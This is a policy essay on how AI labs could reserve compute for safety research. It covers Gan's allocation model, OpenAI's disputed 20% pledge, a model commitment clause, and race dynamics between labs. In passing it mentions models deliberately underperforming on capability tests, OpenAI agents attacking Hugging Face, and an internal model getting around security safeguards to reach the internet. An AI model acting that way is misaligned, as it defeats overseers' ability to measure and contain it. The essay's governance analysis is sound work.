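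The value of extra service has the largest effect and is the hardest to settle. Gan cites estimates that a 10% rise in the price of tokens reduces their use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run. If prices reflect what the last token is worth to customers, the value of an additional token falls quickly as use grows. Customers would lose a great deal from each further cut, and the threshold would be far above 100%. Demand may respond more over longer periods, so the estimates don't rule out Gan's standard case.

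The choice also depends on how much power customers have already given up. In the standard case, once customers have less than 22% of the lab's compute, the lab always loses less by taking power from capabilities research than from customers. If the example lab took all its extra safety power from customers, it would reach this point when safety had 280 megawatts.

### What Anthropic's accounts imply

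Anthropic's accounts suggest that taking power from research would do less harm than taking it from paying customers, since at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to work other than serving them. Gan finds that this is always true once research has more than 64% of compute. One percentage point is a small part of a large research programme, so taking it causes little delay, but it is a much larger part of what remains for customers.

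The accounts aren't quite conclusive, because the 73% also covers other uses, and capabilities research alone may have less than 64%. The shares also change quickly. Anthropic's comparable figure for 2025 was at least 62%, and Gan cites estimates that OpenAI's research share was about three-quarters in 2024 and half in 2025. The example lab resembles OpenAI in 2025, so which work should give up the power depends on what customers could use later.

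Gan also infers from Anthropic's filing that the company sells less computing than customers would buy so that it can keep some for research. A regulator who gave more weight to the risk of catastrophe would value that research less than the company does and cut it before rationing customers further.

Customers were probably short of compute for much of 2026. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. The November surplus weakens this part of the argument, but a surplus of older rental chips doesn't mean that a particular lab can serve everyone who wants its best model.

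### Raising safety early

A lab can get more safety from the same loss of services by doing the safety work earlier. Under Gan's assumptions, giving safety work a constant 14.8% of the power, taken entirely from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The best plan that starts with a larger share and then steps down to a smaller one lowers it to 51%, with the same total loss of services and no delay to capabilities.

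A simpler two-stage plan does nearly as well, at 52%. At the example lab, safety would get 258 megawatts for about the first year, and the power serving customers would drop from 450 megawatts to 242. Safety would then return to 50 megawatts and customers to 450. Capabilities research would keep its 500 megawatts throughout.

Early safety research is worth more because its findings protect the lab from every later danger, and Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development. Customers also lose less from an early cut because the lab has less compute and weaker models then, so each percentage point of compute provides less service than it will a year later.

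Slower growth weakens that last reason. When compute doubles every six months, growth alone makes the best ratio of safety power to customer power fall by at least 10% a month. When chips improve by 40% a year, the minimum fall is about 2% a month. Gan's proof that the ratio should fall requires compute to grow by at least 6% a year, twice the discount rate. A capped lab easily meets this condition if it keeps replacing its chips, but not if it stops buying them.

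Gan doesn't report catastrophe figures for such slow growth. The formulas suggest that the capped example lab would have about a 55% probability of catastrophe under the two-stage plan, compared with 58% under a constant share. Starting early would still help, but about half as much as it does for a lab whose compute doubles every six months.

In practice, the example lab might not have enough well-prepared problems to use 258 megawatts for safety at the start. Safety agents will probably also improve, which is a reason to save some of the power for later. Gan's model allows for this, but waiting could be better only if safety research became more than three times as productive by the milestone. That seems possible, given how quickly Claude took over research tasks at Anthropic in 2026.

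### How far to trust the catastrophe figures

Gan uses "catastrophe" to mean a permanent loss of human control over AI. The 75% figure and the judgement that a stricter safety regime would reduce it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. The model's results follow from these judgements and are not independent evidence for them.

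If the probability starts at 25% instead, the best early plan that takes its power from customers lowers it to 14%. If the probability starts at 5%, the plan lowers it to 2.6%. The threshold is the same in both cases because Gan scales all the dangers by a common factor. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree on which work should give up the power.

They would also need to agree on how well safety research works. If the pause would cut the risk from 75% to only 50%, the best early plan leaves a risk of 58% instead of 51%. If the pause would cut it to 30%, the plan leaves 43%. In a more pessimistic test, Gan assumes that safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are just as large. The probability of catastrophe is then 98% with no extra safety compute and 97% with a constant share of 14.5%.

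More time would help more than a better choice of source. When Gan extends the time to the milestone from 18 months to 36, with compute still doubling every six months, the best early plan lowers the risk from 75% to 25%. Safety research then has twice as long to accumulate.

By comparison, which work gives up the power makes little difference to the lowest risk a lab can reach. At an 11.5% loss of services, cutting research as well as customer services lowers the risk under the best plan by less than one percentage point, compared with cutting customer services alone.

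### The objection from revenue

A lab that depends on sales would answer that Gan counts customers' losses and leaves out the lab's own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. But most of that compute wasn't serving paying customers. In the first half of the year, each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least $6.70.

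If Anthropic had moved 10% of all its compute from paying customers to safety, those customers would have lost more than a third of their share, which was at most 27% of the total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If revenue had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have lost over $6 billion, more than three times its adjusted operating profit for the quarter.

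Meanwhile, the lab would still have to pay for its compute. Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A lab that takes 100 megawatts from its customers may not win all of them back when it restores the power a year later, which would make Gan's early plan more expensive than it looks.

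The lab could try to replace the lost capacity, but quick replacements are expensive. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, according to Sacra, which researches technology companies. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. When data centres open late, the company faces the same choice and has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

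Lost sales could eventually slow capabilities research as well, because revenue pays for the next generation of chips. Gan's model leaves this out. That is reasonable for a lab with a firm power cap over 18 months, since more revenue wouldn't get it much more power in that time, but less reasonable over several years, when the lab could use the money to build new capacity.

If every lab made the same cut, and the industry's customers respond to prices as weakly as the estimates Gan cites suggest, the labs could sell fewer tokens at higher prices and earn almost as much. One lab acting alone couldn't do this, because its customers would go to a competitor. It could start by cutting service to free users, who use power but pay nothing, although some of them would otherwise have become paying customers.

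A lab may be just as unwilling to cut research. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down alone. Taking the power from customers would protect that research but reduce the sales that pay for it.

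## Writing the commitment

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Within a year it had dissolved the team leading that work, and people who knew the team said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise. Both accounts could be true, because the promise didn't specify what counted toward the 20%, what the 20% was a share of, or when the compute was due. A lab drafting a safety commitment also has to decide what triggers it, whether to set a floor or a cap, whether the share changes over time, who may waive it, and what happens if it is broken.

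### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. Near the top, OpenAI announces a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and says it expects many teams to contribute. The goal was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast compute to scale up its work.

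Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said its compute never came near the promised level. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more mid-quarter could ask for "flex" capacity, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published some experiments, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

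Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to questions. After resigning, Leike partly confirmed their account in public, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that it had committed at least 20% of the computing it had secured to AI safety over several years. The company wrote that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding it.

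### What counts

The original wording partly supports OpenAI's letter, because OpenAI did expect work from many teams. But the letter broadened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. In 2023, OpenAI had described the new team's work as separate from its work on misuse, disinformation and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Under the broader wording, all of that other work could count towards the 20%.

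A promise to a named team is easy to check, but it ends if the lab closes the team, as OpenAI did when it moved the 25 or so remaining members of its team to other jobs. A promise to a purpose survives a reorganisation, but gives managers a reason to relabel their projects. The example lab could claim anything from 50 to 150 megawatts of safety research without reassigning any chips, depending on whether it sorted projects by their effects or by their intent. Its commitment therefore needs to name a sorting rule as well as a purpose, and to exclude misuse classifiers and agent monitoring if it is meant to cover only research.

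AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a way to avoid most of this sorting. Compute would count towards the safety minimum if the lab published the results and nearly all the code. Labs would have little reason to count capabilities research towards the minimum, because they would pay for all of it and share the benefit with their competitors. Labs could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

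A lab that has to publish its experiments may keep its best code out of them, and the research may then reveal less about its best models. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let outside auditors approve other exceptions case by case. Some safety research shouldn't be public at all, such as a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon. Publication seems most useful for the disputed projects, where a lab could choose between publishing the work and counting it as capabilities research.

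### The total

News reports disagreed from the start about what the 20% was a share of. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post reported 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include capacity it had ordered but not yet received. For a lab with 1,000 megawatts running and another 500 under contract, 20% would be 200 megawatts if only running capacity counted and 300 if contracted capacity counted too.

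Growth matters much more than this. If a lab promises a share p of the compute it has today, and its compute doubles every d months, then after t months the promised compute is only this share of the total:

p × 2^(−t/d)

If p is 20% and d is six months, compute doubles four times in two years, and the promised share falls to a sixteenth of 20%, or 1.25%.

| Growth in compute | At the start | After one year | After two years | After four years |
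|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.08% |
| 40% a year | 20% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

OpenAI roughly tripled its data centre power in each of 2024 and 2025, so by the end of 2025, 20% of the power it had in July 2023 was at most about 2% of its total. Anyone who heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" in 2023 and took it to mean a continuing fifth of the company's compute thought the promise was much larger than it was.

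A power cap largely removes this problem if the lab makes its promise in megawatts. The example lab's 150 megawatts would remain 15% of its power for as long as the cap lasted, and the safety team would get more computing from that power as better chips replaced old ones. If the lab promised a fixed number of chip-hours, adjusted for chip quality, the safety team's share would shrink by almost half in two years as chips improved. But a cap may last only a year or two, and the lab may rent extra capacity in the meantime. Promising a percentage of all the power the lab uses, wherever the chips are, would cover both cases.

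The size of a promise also depends on whether it is a share of research power or of all power. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. A third of the example lab's 550 research megawatts is 183 megawatts, or 18% of all its power. But the lab could also reach a third without giving safety more power. If it moved 400 megawatts from capabilities research to customers, its existing 50 megawatts for safety would be a third of the research power that remained. A budget also includes salaries, so a lab could spend more on safety without increasing its power.

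### The period

Kahn reports that nobody told OpenAI's team how to spread the 20% over four years. One source listed three possibilities: 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

We can see how much this matters by measuring a safety team's compute in months of the whole lab's compute at its starting level. Over 48 months, a team that gets 20% of the starting compute receives 9.6 of these months, and a team that gets 5% receives 2.4.

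| What the lab gives safety for four years | Compute doubles every six months | Chips improve 40% a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of its starting compute | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% of its starting compute | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 20% of whatever compute it has at the time | 441 | 20 | 9.6 |

For a fast-growing lab, the most generous reading of the commitment is worth 184 times as much as the least generous. For a lab with a power cap and steadily improving chips, the ratio is about eight.

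OpenAI could keep the promise with an even smaller share of its compute by delaying. If its compute doubled every six months throughout, it could wait until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, and then deliver all 9.6 months' worth with 0.6% of that year's compute. The people Kahn interviewed can therefore be right that the team got far less than it expected, even though OpenAI can still meet the literal pledge with very little of its compute.

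An annual average allows the same trick on a smaller scale. Suppose the example lab promises safety research an average of 150 megawatts over a year. It could provide 50 megawatts for the first nine months and 450 for the last three. By then, it might already have released the model the research was supposed to make safe.

Very short averaging periods are also a problem because large training runs start and stop. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs report their compute every two weeks, but a lab can report that often and still be held to its committed share over a longer period. A quarterly average with a lower monthly minimum would let the example lab finish a training run on time without leaving its safety team short of compute until December.

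### The trigger

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a commitment that starts when models reach a certain level of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Safety would get 25% of compute by 205 points, and more as models improved further. The strongest public model scored 169 at the time of the worst AI-assisted attack so far, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

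The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl with the Binance theft. Chernobyl caused about $700 billion of damage, 117 to 233 times the theft's $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles with every five points, as ptd assumes, AI would become dangerous enough to match Chernobyl at 203 to 208 points.

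ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. Five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that AI agents could complete, and nobody has shown that the damage they can do doubles as well. The share of a power station's cost that pays for safety also reveals little about how much research an unsolved problem needs. The proposal is better understood as a compromise that companies might accept, and ptd defends it mainly as a precedent for stricter rules.

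The commitment's timing is a more serious weakness. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts that at about 210 points, AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything. The commitment would take effect only five points earlier, at 205. In Gan's model, safety research is worth most when it comes early, and a lab needs months to prepare good problems for its agents. A team that received 250 megawatts at that stage would have little time to use them well.

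A lab can also influence when it reaches the trigger. If the commitment refers to public models, the lab can delay a release and use the model internally. If it refers to internal models, the lab can make them do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the models on the tested tasks and checking whether their scores jumped, but they would need access to the lab's unreleased models.

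The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. It also warns that by the time people agree AI has passed the milestone, AI may have passed more dangerous ones. Lifland distinguishes conditional limits, which depend on something like a risk assessment, from unconditional limits, which apply throughout. For a modest share such as 15%, an unconditional start date seems better. A lab could still use a capability threshold to raise the share later.

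### Floors and caps

A floor sets a minimum for safety research, and a cap sets a maximum for capabilities research. If the example lab accepts a floor of 150 megawatts, it can take the extra 100 from customers and keep capabilities research at full speed. A cap of 400 megawatts would delay capabilities research, but the lab can give the freed 100 to customers and do no more safety research than before.

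Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In their invented example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Of the freed compute, 32 percentage points go to customers and about seven each to safety research and misuse classifiers. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by one year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

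The AI Futures Project earlier proposed floors of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Together, these cap capabilities research at 5%.

This table applies several of these rules to the example lab. The assumptions are that extra power for safety research comes from capabilities research, chips improve by 40% a year, and safety research has no spillover. The delays come from Gan's formula for a milestone 18 months away.

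| Rule | Safety | Capabilities | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research power for safety | 183 MW | 367 MW | 2.6 months |
| 20% of all power for safety | 200 MW | 350 MW | 3.0 months |
| 25% of all power for safety | 250 MW | 300 MW | 4.5 months |
| At most 15% of all power for capabilities | 50 MW or more | 150 MW | 12 months |
| 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 250 MW | 50 MW | 28 months |

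With the 15% cap, the formula happens to agree with Dean and Larsen's estimate but measures the delay to a different milestone. If compute doubled every six months, the delay would be seven months. The 28-month figure is less reliable, because a lab with a tenth of its former power couldn't simply run its largest training jobs at a tenth of the size. The AI Futures Project also expects spillover from the safety research to be worth another 5% of compute for capabilities, which would reduce the delay to about 17 months.

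A percentage cap restricts capabilities research less as the lab grows. Cutting its share of compute from 50% to 15% initially reduces the compute it gets by 70%. If the lab's total compute doubles every six months, the capabilities team has as much as it started with after ten months. If the lab's power is capped and its compute grows only through better chips, this takes about three and a half years.

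Labs can also evade each kind of limit in a different way. A lab with a floor on safety research benefits from labeling capabilities research as safety research, or from giving the safety team old chips that nobody else wants. If capabilities research is capped instead, the lab benefits from labeling it as almost anything else, including product development. It can also move the work outside the company, for example by paying another firm to generate training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore prohibit labs that must reserve a minimum share for customers from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. Even then, a lab could stockpile training data before the limit took effect.

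The example lab is considering a plan that gives 400 megawatts to capabilities, 150 to safety and 450 to customers. If it wants that plan, it needs both a floor for safety research and a cap on capabilities research. Doubtful projects should count toward the cap but not the floor, and sorting projects by their effects achieves this. However, useful work with two purposes, such as training models to find mistakes in code, then has to compete with the next flagship model for the 400 megawatts.

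### A constant or changing share

A lab might prefer to wait until it knows how well safety research works. Gan tests how much a regulator would lose by fixing constant shares now. The test covers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its findings carry over to stronger models, whether it advances capabilities, and whether the danger continues after the milestone. For each possibility, the regulator's regret is:

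regret = risk of catastrophe under the fixed shares − risk under the best constant shares, chosen with full knowledge

The regulator considers only splits that keep lost services and delay within agreed limits in every case, and picks the one whose largest regret is smallest. In the ten cases without spillover, the regret is never more than 0.28 percentage points. It is this low because customers lose the same services and face the same delay under a given split whether safety research works well or badly. The regulator therefore knows in advance which splits stay within the limits, and Gan finds that the best of them is nearly the same in every case.

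With spillover, the same split causes less delay and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would use the slack for more safety research. The largest regret is then 5.9 points in Gan's main case, where customers can use all the power that capabilities research frees at the milestone. Learning in advance whether there is spillover would eliminate this regret, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

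A commitment can therefore fix the share early and still allow one kind of revision, an increase if measurements show substantial spillover. The regrets are small, but the fixed shares in Gan's main case still leave a 99% probability of catastrophe if the danger continues after the milestone.

Keeping the share constant worsens the outcome more than choosing it early does, because the best plans in Gan's model start high and then step down. ptd would instead raise the share as models become more capable. The AI Futures Project would also start low, at about 5%, so that a lab would do little harm even if it used the whole amount for capabilities while auditors were learning their job.

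Gan assumes that a safety team can use a large share from the first day and that everyone can tell what counts as safety research. Neither is likely to be true at the start. A short ramp would give the example lab time to prepare experiments and test its accounting, and would keep most of the benefit of starting early. A ramp of 100 megawatts for one quarter and 150 after that would be enough.

Constant limits on capabilities research have a different weakness. According to the AI Futures Project, they gain most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety. A lab could add a deployment lag, which restricts it to using models at least some months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, think a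 compute cap is about as good as a lag or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more lasting benefits.

### Waivers and breaches

The OpenAI executives who controlled compute could also, in effect, decide not to honour the pledge. Kahn's sources said the vice president of research told the team about the refusals and the chief technology officer took part in some of the decisions. They said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to get it compute. He stopped working at the company after voting in November 2023 to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five sources said the shortages then got worse, though another said they had existed from the beginning.

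The authority to waive a commitment should belong to someone who doesn't run capabilities research or sales, such as an independent committee of the board. A lab does need some exceptions. It might need every available chip for a security emergency, or its utility might interrupt supply. But customer demand will exceed supply in many ordinary months, so a waiver for "business needs" would soon make the commitment ineffective. A time limit and a duty to return the diverted power later would discourage casual use of waivers.

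Competition is the hardest exception to draft. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped entirely. If each lab could decide for itself that a rival was too close, the exception would apply almost all the time, so an outside body would have to decide, using a test agreed in advance.

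OpenAI's announcement set no penalty for providing less compute than promised, and the company suffered little beyond bad publicity and some resignations when it fell short. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their compute figures in documents that carry penalties for false reporting. They would start with the safety frameworks that labs publish under California's SB 53 and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible.

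Punishing false reports doesn't replace the missed safety research. A fine may not either, since a lab short of power might gladly pay it and keep the megawatts. Repayment in power is a more direct remedy. If the example lab gives safety 100 megawatts instead of 150 for a quarter, it falls short by about 110,000 megawatt-hours. Repaying one and a half times that amount over the next quarter would cut capabilities research by 75 megawatts, from 400 to 325. The lab would then lose more capabilities research by breaking its promise than by keeping it.

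### A model clause

The example lab could write its commitment like this:

1. **Shares.** From 1 January 2027 until 31 December 2028, the Company will use at least 15% of its chip electricity for safety research and at most 40% for capabilities research, averaged over each quarter. In the first quarter, these limits are 10% and 45%. Safety research will receive at least 10% in every month.
2. **Total.** Chip electricity means all the electricity that AI chips use for the Company's work, including rented chips and chips that contractors run on its behalf. Idle chips do not count towards the safety minimum.
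3. **Definitions.** Work that gives more than a minimal benefit to capabilities is capabilities research, whatever its purpose. Misuse classifiers and routine monitoring of models are not safety research.
4. **Hardware.** The chips that the Company uses for safety research will do at least as much computing per megawatt-hour, on average, as those it uses for capabilities research.
5. **Revision.** The Company may raise the safety minimum at any time. It will do so if its auditor finds that a megawatt of safety research advances capabilities more than a fifth as much as a megawatt of capabilities research.
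6. **Waiver.** Only the independent members of the board may suspend these limits, for at most 30 days in any year, and only for a security emergency or a loss of power supply. They will publish their reasons within a week, and the Company will return the missing safety power within two quarters.
7. **Breach.** If safety research receives too little power without a waiver, the Company will give it one and a half times the shortfall in the next quarter, taken entirely from capabilities research. If capabilities research exceeds its maximum, the Company will deduct one and a half times the excess from its next quarter's allowance.
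8. **Reporting.** The Company will publish a Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure every quarter.

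## Whether labs would commit and regulators could require it

A lab that moves 100 megawatts from capabilities research to safety falls about two months behind an identical rival that doesn't, but neither falls behind if both move the power. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training for safety reasons, so leading labs will sometimes slow down alone. But neither appears to have promised to reserve a share of its compute for safety that year, and no law appears to require one.

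### Two labs with equal power

Suppose labs A and B each start like the example lab, with 500 of its 1,000 megawatts in capabilities research and 18 months until the milestone. Both have power caps, and their chips improve by 40% a year. If only A moves 100 megawatts to safety, it reaches the milestone 1.9 months after B. If both do, they reach it together at 19.9 months.

A's best choice depends on how much it minds losing. Score a safe finish by A as 1, a safe finish by B as v (somewhere between 0 and 1), and a catastrophe as 0. Assume that whichever lab finishes first determines the outcome, and that a tie gives each an even chance of being that lab. Under Gan's assumptions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25% if the winner kept safety at 50 megawatts and 47% if it moved the extra 100. A's expected score is then:

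| | B keeps its 100 MW | B moves 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its 100 MW | 0.25 × (1 + v)/2 | 0.25 |
| A moves 100 MW | 0.25 × v | 0.47 × (1 + v)/2 |

A should not move alone, because a lab that had done less safety research would then finish first. If B moves and v is above 0.06, A does better by moving too. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it trusts the other to.

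The result changes if the labs think AI is less dangerous. This case reduces all the dangers by the same factor, as Gan's tests do.

| Chance of catastrophe with 50 MW for safety | With 150 MW | A keeps its side of the deal if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53% | 0.06 |
| 25% | 14.5% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 2.8% | 0.95 |

A lab that puts the danger at 5% would break the deal unless it was almost as happy for its rival to win as to win itself. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore also disagree about whether rivals would keep a promise to each other.

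RogerDearnaley, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), describes a lab that expects things to go right about 80% of the time if it leads and 60% if a rival does. That lab values a rival's lead at three-quarters of its own, which is almost exactly the break-even point when the danger is 25%. The commenter also says that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has repeatedly put the danger at 15 to 25%. On those numbers, Anthropic would have little reason to keep an unenforced deal but good reason to want an enforced one.

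Regular reporting makes cheating less attractive. If A secretly keeps its 100 megawatts for a quarter before B finds out and takes back its own 100, A gains less than ten days.

### How large a two-month gap is

A lab that leads by more than 1.9 months can shift power to alignment research without its rivals doing the same and still finish first. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A two-month delay would therefore erase many leading American labs' lead over the next American lab, but only a sixth to a third of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

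This is one executive's estimate, made while he was arguing that his own company's six-week delay was a real sacrifice. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a lab that loses two months now loses as much progress as it would have lost in four months then.

Gan's regulator allows no milestone to slip by more than 12 months, a limit that represents the risk of a rival overtaking the lab. Twelve months fits the gap with China at its widest. A lab whose closest rival is American would need a limit of two or three months, which would allow it to move 100 megawatts out of capabilities research but not 200.

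### What race models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the best-known formal model of this problem. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be, and every unit of care reduces its speed by one unit. The fastest team wins, and its level of care, s, is the chance that it avoids disaster. Enmity, e, is how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own success, which is 1 − v in the notation above.

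Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can overtake by being slightly less careful than s − Δ. It would then win, with a chance of about s − Δ of avoiding disaster. If it stays behind, the leader's success is worth (1 − e) × s to it. The leader can be careful only up to the point where overtaking stops being worthwhile:

s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, so s = Δ/e

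For the example lab, this gives a rough limit on how much of the extra 100 megawatts a leader can commit. Committing all of it would set the lab back 1.9 months. A leader with a one-month advantage can commit just over half if e is 1, meaning each lab thinks losing is as bad as disaster, and all of it if e is 0.5. Reducing hostility between labs can therefore improve safety as much as a longer lead.

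In the same model, adding teams increases the danger, and so does giving teams more information about one another's capabilities. This complicates the case for having labs publish how they use their compute, since a report showing that two labs are nearly tied could make both less careful. However, the teams in the model can't make binding promises. Labs that can make them need to see each other's compute use to check that the promises are kept, so disclosure is safer with a commitment than without one.

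Jensen and colleagues (2023) study racing developers who buy compute and split it between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, a higher price for compute makes them safer only if performance responds more strongly to compute than safety does. A power cap resembles a steep rise in that price. In Gan's standard case, 1% more compute speeds up capabilities research by 0.5% and safety learning by about 0.25%, so a cap should push competing labs somewhat towards safety. If safety agents had plenty of well-prepared problems, safety learning could instead respond more strongly to compute than capabilities research does.

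According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) model firms that choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, and compare them with a single planner. Gan's model also lets a lab take power from serving customers, so a lab acting alone can give up sales instead of its place in the race. In two companion papers, Gan extends the same equations to competing labs and to agreements between countries.

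### A rival without a power cap

If only A has a power cap, B would double its compute every six months and finish in 18 months. A could increase its compute only through better chips, so the same research would take it about 26 months.

| | A finishes after | B finishes after | A's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moves 10% of its compute | 26.2 months | 18.0 months | 8.2 months |
| Both move 10% | 28.7 months | 19.3 months | 9.5 months |
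| Only A moves 10% | 28.7 months | 18.0 months | 10.7 months |
| Only B moves 10% | 26.2 months | 19.3 months | 6.9 months |

When both labs make the same cut, A now falls another 1.3 months behind, because growth shortens B's delay. To lose as much time as A, B would have to cut capabilities research from 50% of its compute to 32%, rather than 40%. A lab with a cap should therefore prefer an agreement on the pace of progress, while a lab without one should prefer equal percentages.

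B could also avoid the delay by buying more compute. At its rate of growth, it adds 10% in about 25 days. A can't do this under the cap, so it loses time instead of spending money.

But A's safety share also affects the race less, since A is already eight months behind. If A has no realistic chance of finishing first, it gives up little by doing more safety research. The research can still help if B is willing to use it, which is a reason to publish the results.

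The same problem arises between countries if China can add power faster than the United States. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that limited missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is weaker for AI because, unlike with missiles, a country may not know it has fallen behind, and AI systems can help design their successors. Amodei would also keep export controls on AI chips to China, which would slow China's growth in compute even if its power supply kept growing.

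### What the labs did in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. That summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he argued that the attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He asked frontier companies to give outside evaluators lasting access. He also asked companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

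Parekh reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported him within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Amodei said only that Anthropic devotes a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Five days later, the company estimated that safety used about 6% of its research compute.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Because the delay was a response to an incident, it is weaker evidence that a lab would slow down as a precaution.

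On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord has four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering making them binding. Neither Mascellino nor Open Magazine lists a commitment to a share of compute. A board that oversees safety could ask how much compute safety research gets, but a lab could satisfy all four layers without changing that amount.

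Anthropic took the most costly steps on November 30, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if safety and security hadn't improved enough by then.

Six weeks is about 1.4 months, nearly three-quarters of the delay that the example lab would accept by moving 100 megawatts. The comparison overstates what Anthropic gave up if its other capabilities research continued at full speed. Still, a leading company accepted the delay days after its stock market debut and without a matching promise from any rival, which a lab shouldn't do in the simple two-lab game. Anthropic may have thought its lead was long enough, or expected its example to influence the others. Amodei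 calls the second idea a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's responsible practices because they compete for staff and customers who care about those practices.

Investors didn't punish the company that day. Its shares closed up 15.9%, though a single day's price reflects a lot of other news.

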